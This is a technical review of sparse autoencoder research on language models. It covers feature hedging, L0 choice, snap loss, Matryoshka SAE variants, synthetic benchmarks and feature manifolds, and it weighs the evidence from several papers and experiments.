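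In SAEs trained on 1 billion tokens at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK and 250–300 for JumpReLU. JumpReLU SAEs also did much better than BatchTopK SAEs at probing when L0 was high, perhaps because each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold.

There may be no single right L0 for a whole SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected training activations onto the decoder directions, expecting the values to spread more widely around zero when latents mix more features. The spread was wide at L0s of 10 and 2,000, and narrow at 200. At 750 the spread around zero was narrower still, but a second group of strong projections appeared. The researchers suspect that 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others.

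The agreement between $c_{\text{dec}}$ and probing is useful evidence because the two measures are computed very differently. However, probing results could be poor at low L0 only because a latent that seldom fires gives a classifier little information, even if the latent doesn't mix features. $c_{\text{dec}}$ can also change for reasons other than mixing, since the true directions of related concepts may be similar. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend $c_{\text{dec}}$ for ruling out clearly wrong L0 values, especially ones that are too low, and not for finding an exact optimum.

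These results seem to conflict with the small effect of L0 on hedging degree. One likely reason for the difference is that a BatchTopK SAE keeps the same $k$ when it gains latents. Any mixing due to a low $k$ persists in both the extended SAE and the control, so subtracting the control removes much of its effect. Hedging degree tests whether an SAE has too few latents, so it can miss most of the damage caused by a low $k$.

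If the right L0 is about 200, many SAEs in use are too sparse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso collected the L0 of public SAEs listed on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents, and found that most were below 100. The comparison is rough because the right L0 depends on the model, the layer and the width. In their synthetic experiments, for example, it was lower for narrower SAEs. The estimate of 200–250 comes from layer 12 of one model, so an L0 of 80 could be fine for a different SAE.

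### Does hedging explain the weak results of SAEs?

Interest in hedging comes largely from two disappointing comparisons. In one, by Kantamneni and colleagues, SAE latents were worse at detecting concepts than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's labelled activations. According to Chanin and colleagues, this was true both on data similar to the training examples and on different kinds of data, even when the probes were trained on very few examples.

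The other comparison, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), tests steering as well as detection. It compares SAEs with prompting, finetuning, linear probes, steering vectors and other methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the steering test, a model answers ordinary instructions while the method pushes it towards a concept such as baseball. A second language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. Prompting did best, finetuning came second and, according to the paper's subtitle, even simple baselines outperform SAEs.

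Chanin and Garriga-Alonso explain how mixing could harm steering. If a latent contains many correlated features, adding its direction to the activations turns them all on at once. The result may be a combination that never occurs in normal use, such as a token that is a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish. Negative components could be worse, because the reverse of a feature's direction does not necessarily represent a concept.

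The argument is plausible, but it is still a suspicion, as is the original claim about hedging and poor performance, because neither paper tested whether SAEs with a higher hedging degree are worse at detection or steering. In the sweep at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the probing scores (F1) differ by at most about a tenth, so a better L0 helps modestly.

SAEs may also do worse than probes for simpler reasons. A probe is trained on labels for the exact concept being tested, while an SAE is trained without labels and may divide concepts up differently from the people who wrote the test. Even an SAE that didn't mix features could do worse for this reason alone.

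In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) attribute part of the gap in steering to the choice of latents. They used Gemma Scope SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, and matched latents to concepts using user-assigned tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches that passed their filters and tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. On the *AxBench* scale, several sets of these latents came close to the published score for LoRA, a finetuning method that trains small additional matrices, but prompting still scored higher.

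The comparison favors the SAEs, because Jørgensen and Hansen chose concepts for which a good latent existed, while *AxBench* measured LoRA on a different set. Prompting scores also rose, possibly because the new labels were simpler. Still, choosing and labelling latents differently should not have helped this much if mixing were the main obstacle to steering.

Their results also count against the idea that low L0 is the cause. The SAEs that came close to LoRA had an L0 of only 10 or 11, far below 200, and denser SAEs did not steer much better. These results don't fully refute the idea, because the denser SAEs may also have been too sparse, and mixed latents may still steer well enough to get a good score on a scale of 0 to 2.

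The gain from selection was smaller in *From Input to Output* (2026), which kept the standard benchmark's concepts. It used a language model to judge which Gemma Scope latents were likely to steer well, based on what activates each latent and how it changes the model's output. On 500 concept-latent pairs from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, this filter raised the average score, measured over different shares of retained pairs, by 23.2%, from an unfiltered 0.140 to about 0.17 out of a possible 2. Most of the shortfall on these concepts remains after filtering. Hedging could contribute to it, as could missing latents, poor labels and the steering method.

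## Trials of proposed fixes

An SAE for a language model will probably always have fewer latents than there are features, so the proposed fixes change the training loss instead of the width. One drops the squared error, because an SAE can lower it by mixing correlated features. The others adjust Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption but contain narrow inner SAEs that are prone to hedging.

### Snap loss

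In the forum version of their work, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso proposed snap loss. The SAE trains on MSE at first, then switches to the unsquared error $\|a - \hat{a}\|_2$, the length of the difference between the activation and its reconstruction.

The one-latent SAE with a parent and a child feature shows why this can work. If the latent tilts towards the child by an angle $\theta$ of up to 45 degrees, the unsquared error is $\sin\theta$ when the parent is alone and $\cos\theta - \sin\theta$ when both features are present. The expected loss is

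$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = p_p \sin\theta + p_{pc}\,(\cos\theta - \sin\theta)$$

and its slope at $\theta = 0$ is $p_p - p_{pc}$. If the parent occurs alone more often than with the child, even a tiny tilt towards the child raises the loss, so the correct direction is a local minimum. Under squared error, a tiny tilt costs almost nothing on the parent-only inputs, and mixing always pays.

The initial MSE phase matters because the unsquared error can have a second minimum at 45 degrees, an even mixture of the two features. In one case the researchers plotted, with $p_p = 0.35$ and $p_{pc} = 0.2$, the unsquared error is 0.20 at the parent direction and 0.25 at the even mixture. MSE has only one minimum, at about 24 degrees in this case, and the unsquared error decreases steadily from there to the parent direction at zero degrees. According to the formula, starting with MSE works only if the parent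 occurs alone at least 1.5 times as often as with the child. Otherwise the latent ends up at the even mixture.

Snap loss recovered the right feature in the single-latent runs with hierarchical, correlated and anti-correlated features. It also set the decoder bias to zero, because the constant that minimizes unsquared error is a kind of median, and a feature present on 20% of inputs has a median of zero.

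The researchers then tried a synthetic model with 20 features and an SAE with five latents. Five features were active on about 25% of inputs and uncorrelated with one another, while the other 15 were active on about 10%. Snap loss gave much cleaner latents than MSE. But when the researchers raised the rate for the other 15 features from 10% to 15%, which strengthened the effective correlations, snap loss no longer prevented mixing. It also failed when a parent feature had 14 children and never occurred without at least one of them.

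These failures probably have the same cause. The correct direction is a minimum only because a clean latent reconstructs some inputs perfectly, and there are no such inputs when the parent never occurs alone. In the 20-feature model, if the 15 extra features were independent, about 21% of inputs would contain none of them before the change and only 9% after it.

For language models, the researchers trained SAEs with about 32,000 latents at four L0 values from 20 to 80, with five random seeds for each. They evaluated these SAEs with tests from *SAEBench*, a suite by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues. The unsquared error made no distinguishable difference, whether they used it throughout training or switched to it partway through. They took this to mean that hedging in language models is either very large or too small to notice.

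There is a simpler explanation. An SAE for a language model leaves some error on nearly every input. If that error has length $R$, a small extra error of length $\delta$ at right angles to it changes the total to

$$\sqrt{R^2 + \delta^2} \approx R + \frac{\delta^2}{2R}$$

The penalty for the extra error is again proportional to its square, so snap loss behaves much like MSE. We can therefore infer little from the null result about how much hedging there is.

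### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, set out to prevent absorption. Their design takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. It orders the latents and requires the first $m$ of them to reconstruct the input without the rest, at several sizes $m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|a - \hat{a}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

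Here $\hat{a}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of sizes $m$, or levels. Designs with a sparsity penalty add it at each level.

Suppose the latent for "Cities in USA" (the parent) is in an inner level and the latent for "New York" (the child) is only in the outer one. In an ordinary SAE, the parent latent can stay off on "New York" without increasing the error, because the child latent supplies the parent's direction. The inner level can't use the child latent, so its squared error on "New York" rises from 1 to 2 if the parent latent stays off, which discourages absorption.

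Bussmann and colleagues tested a Matryoshka SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents in five levels, the smallest with 2,048. At an L0 of 40, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent to identify a word's first letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. But it explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for the BatchTopK SAE, and took about 50% longer to train.

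Matryoshka SAEs also scored much better than six other designs on two tests of whether latents isolate single concepts:

- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which every nurse is a woman. The researcher switches off the latents that represent gender and measures how well the classifier then identifies professions.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** uses a separate classifier for each of several classes. The researcher switches off the latents for one class. The score is high if that class's classifier gets worse and the others don't.

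In the comparison by Karvonen and colleagues, the advantage on such tests grew with the size of the SAE.

However, an inner level that has a latent for a parent feature but none for its child has the same problem as the one-latent SAE, so the parent's latent mixes in part of the child feature. Because all levels share the same latents, the full SAE has this mixing too.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso saw this hedging in a synthetic model from the original Matryoshka work, with 20 features that included three parents with three children each. They used levels of 3, 12 and 20 latents, and all three latents in the innermost level contained components of the child features. Bussmann and colleagues had reported only small stray components in their own synthetic test, where they drew new level sizes at random for every batch, which may have weakened the pressure to hedge at any particular size.

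In language models, SAEs about as narrow as a Matryoshka SAE's innermost level of 2,048 latents had a far higher hedging degree than wide SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs still score well, so either they reduce absorption enough to outweigh the added hedging, or hedging barely affects the test scores.

### Balancing the levels

Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two failures cancel out, since absorption gives the parent's encoder negative components of the child features and hedging gives it positive ones. Their balance Matryoshka SAE multiplies each level's loss $\ell_m$ by a weight $\beta_m$:

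$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} + \sum_m \beta_m\,\ell_m$$

where $\ell_m$ is the squared error of the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, plus any sparsity penalty on them. With every weight at 1, this is a standard Matryoshka SAE. With every weight except the outermost at 0, it is an ordinary SAE.

The test of this idea used a parent feature that was active on 25% of inputs and three children, each present on 15% of the inputs that contained the parent. The SAE had four latents, with only the parent's latent in the inner level, and training started from the correct solution. With an inner weight of 0, absorption pushed the parent's encoder in the negative direction. When the parent's latent learned only from the inner level (a "detached" loss, equivalent to an infinite weight), hedging pushed the encoder in the positive direction. An inner weight of 0.25 gave a nearly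 perfect SAE.

Cancellation can't account for the decoder, because absorption adds no negative components to the parent's decoder. A simple calculation suggests why the decoder can still come out almost clean. Suppose the parent's latent outputs 1 whenever the parent is active, and its decoder contains an amount $\varepsilon$ of a child that accompanies the parent with probability $q$. When the child is present, its own latent can correct the full reconstruction, so only the inner level has an error. When the child is absent, both levels have a squared error of $\varepsilon^2$. The loss per input containing the parent is

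$$\beta\left[q(1-\varepsilon)^2 + (1-q)\varepsilon^2\right] + (1-q)\varepsilon^2$$

which is lowest at

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\beta q}{1 + \beta - q}$$

| Inner weight | Observed child components in the parent's encoder | Calculated amount of each child in the parent's decoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Negative | 0 |
| 0.25 | Almost none | 0.03 |
| Detached | Positive | 0.15 |

A low weight therefore reduces hedging in the decoder without removing it. Any weight above zero leaves some.

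The formula also shows why a single weight can't suit every child, since $\varepsilon$ increases with $q$. Chanin and colleagues changed the children's probabilities to 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5. The best weight they found by hand, about 0.17, left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common one. For these two children, the formula gives 0.003 and 0.13 in the decoder. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent, but did not try it.

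A trial on Gemma-2-2B used Matryoshka SAEs with levels of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents at an L0 of 40. The outermost level had a weight of 1, and each inner level's weight was that of the next level out times a fixed multiplier. Each multiplier was tested with ten seeds. A multiplier of about 0.75, which gives the innermost level a weight of 0.32, did better than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on TPP, sparse probing and the number of latents per first letter, and absorption remained low.

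SCR was an exception, with better scores at higher multipliers. Chanin and colleagues expected SCR and TPP to measure the same thing and could not fully explain the disagreement. Switching off a gender latent that also contains correlated features may remove more of the bias. That could help on SCR but hurt on TPP, which penalizes damage to other classes.

The ten seeds make it unlikely that the gains at 0.75 are noise. But none of these metrics measures hedging directly, and a lower weight on the inner levels also shifts training toward the full reconstruction, which could explain the gains without a reduction in hedging. Comparing the hedging degree of the inner levels at different multipliers would help separate the two explanations.

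No one seems to have independently tested the level weights, although Matryoshka training has spread. Google used a version of the Matryoshka loss to train its public SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). The stated reason was to reduce absorption (*Announcing Gemma Scope 2*). Google's team also used the first latents of these SAEs to initialize models that span several layers. Those latents are the most exposed to hedging, so any mixing in them could carry over, at least until further training changes them.

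### A benchmark with 16,384 known features

SAEBench can't show whether a latent matches a true feature, and its scores vary considerably between training runs. *SynthSAEBench* avoids both problems by using synthetic data, on a much larger scale than earlier experiments. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The features are randomly correlated, and an average of 34 are active at once. About two thirds belong to hierarchies in which a parent can have only one active child at a time. The standard SAE is deliberately narrow, with 4,096 latents.

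Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched each latent to the true feature closest to its decoder direction and measured how well the latent detected that feature. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 score of about 0.88. Linear probes, which had the advantage of labels, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The benchmark reproduces the gap seen between SAEs and probes in language models.

*SynthSAEBench* also gives further evidence that an SAE can reconstruct activations well and still learn bad features. It tested matching-pursuit SAEs, a design from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) that chooses latents one at a time: it takes the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on what remains. These SAEs had the best reconstruction of any design but poor F1 scores. When the number of dimensions was reduced, so that the feature directions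 overlapped more, their reconstruction improved further but they matched the true features less well. The paper concludes that the SAEs were exploiting accidental overlaps between features.

Hedging should contribute to the gap between SAEs and probes, but the benchmark doesn't show that hedging causes most of the gap. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the random correlations from zero to 2.5 times the standard strength, F1 fell only slightly. Reconstruction improved for every design except Matryoshka SAEs, as one would expect if the SAEs were using the correlations to mix features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think overlapping directions and hierarchy have a larger effect than the random correlations. But hierarchy is itself a strong correlation and was present throughout, so this test doesn't rule out a large effect from hedging.

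F1 is also insensitive to some hedging. It depends only on when a latent is active, and adding a child feature to a parent's latent may not change that, because the parent is already present whenever the child is.

### Better detection without clean directions

A later experiment separated these two aspects more clearly. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (March 2026), Chanin describes having Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 run experiments on the benchmark in a loop, with occasional suggestions. This raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, matching the probes, without adding latents.

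Several changes contributed. Training started with a higher $k$ and lowered it gradually. Latents moved between Matryoshka levels according to how often they fired, and the intermediate levels no longer influenced the levels inside them. The encoder also gained a correction step that encodes the part of the activation that the first pass failed to reconstruct, adds 0.3 times the result to the original values, and selects the active latents again.

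Chanin had assumed that hedging would make such accurate detection impossible in an SAE this narrow. The accurate detection is strong evidence that narrowness alone does not explain the poor detection scores on the benchmark.

The decoder directions improved less, with their average cosine similarity to the true features rising from 0.78 to 0.84. To find the upper limit, Chanin trained a decoder with 4,096 latents on the true feature activations, equivalent to having a perfect encoder. This decoder reached only about 0.87 (an angle of roughly 30 degrees). With a latent for every feature, a well-trained decoder would recover the directions exactly, so most of this shortfall must come from the missing features. Chanin doubts that an SAE with 4,096 latents can exceed 0.87 without a new reconstruction loss.

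On this benchmark, hedging harms latents' decoder directions more than their ability to detect features. If language models behave the same way, hedging should matter more for steering than for detection.

Chanin suspects that the changes fit this synthetic model too closely, since Claude optimized the same scores reported in the write-up. Tests on language models have been inconclusive so far. The correction step seemed to break the SAEs at its original strength, and at lower strengths Chanin couldn't distinguish its effect from noise. Evaluating a single change properly can cost more than $1,000 in computing.

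### Are non-linear concepts to blame?

Every feature in *SynthSAEBench* is a single direction by construction, yet none of the SAEs tested recovered the features perfectly. The failures of SAEs therefore can't all be explained by the common suggestion that language models may not represent concepts as single directions, which would prevent any SAE from recovering them properly. The later F1 of 0.97 weakens this argument when it comes to detecting features, but the limit of 0.87 on decoder directions still supports it.

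The benchmark can't show that non-linear concepts are harmless in real models. Its feature directions may also be simpler than real ones, because they don't depend on which features occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) found that small non-linear networks can arrange correlated features so that their overlap helps reconstruction. If language models do this too, a latent for one feature will resemble a correlated feature even when the SAE has recovered the first feature correctly.

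Feature manifolds, which are concepts that occupy a curve or surface, could worsen the problem. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points on a circle and found that additional latents kept lowering the loss slightly by dividing the circle into smaller arcs. An SAE might therefore use many latents for one common manifold instead of learning rarer features. In one of their simulations, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

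Michaud and colleagues' model assumes that each latent responds to only one feature, so it leaves out hedging. But if real SAEs use their latents to subdivide manifolds, their effective width is much smaller than their latent count, and more features lack a latent of their own. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in practice. When the points in their synthetic data also varied in distance from the center, the SAEs stopped subdividing the manifold early, and extra latents brought little further benefit.
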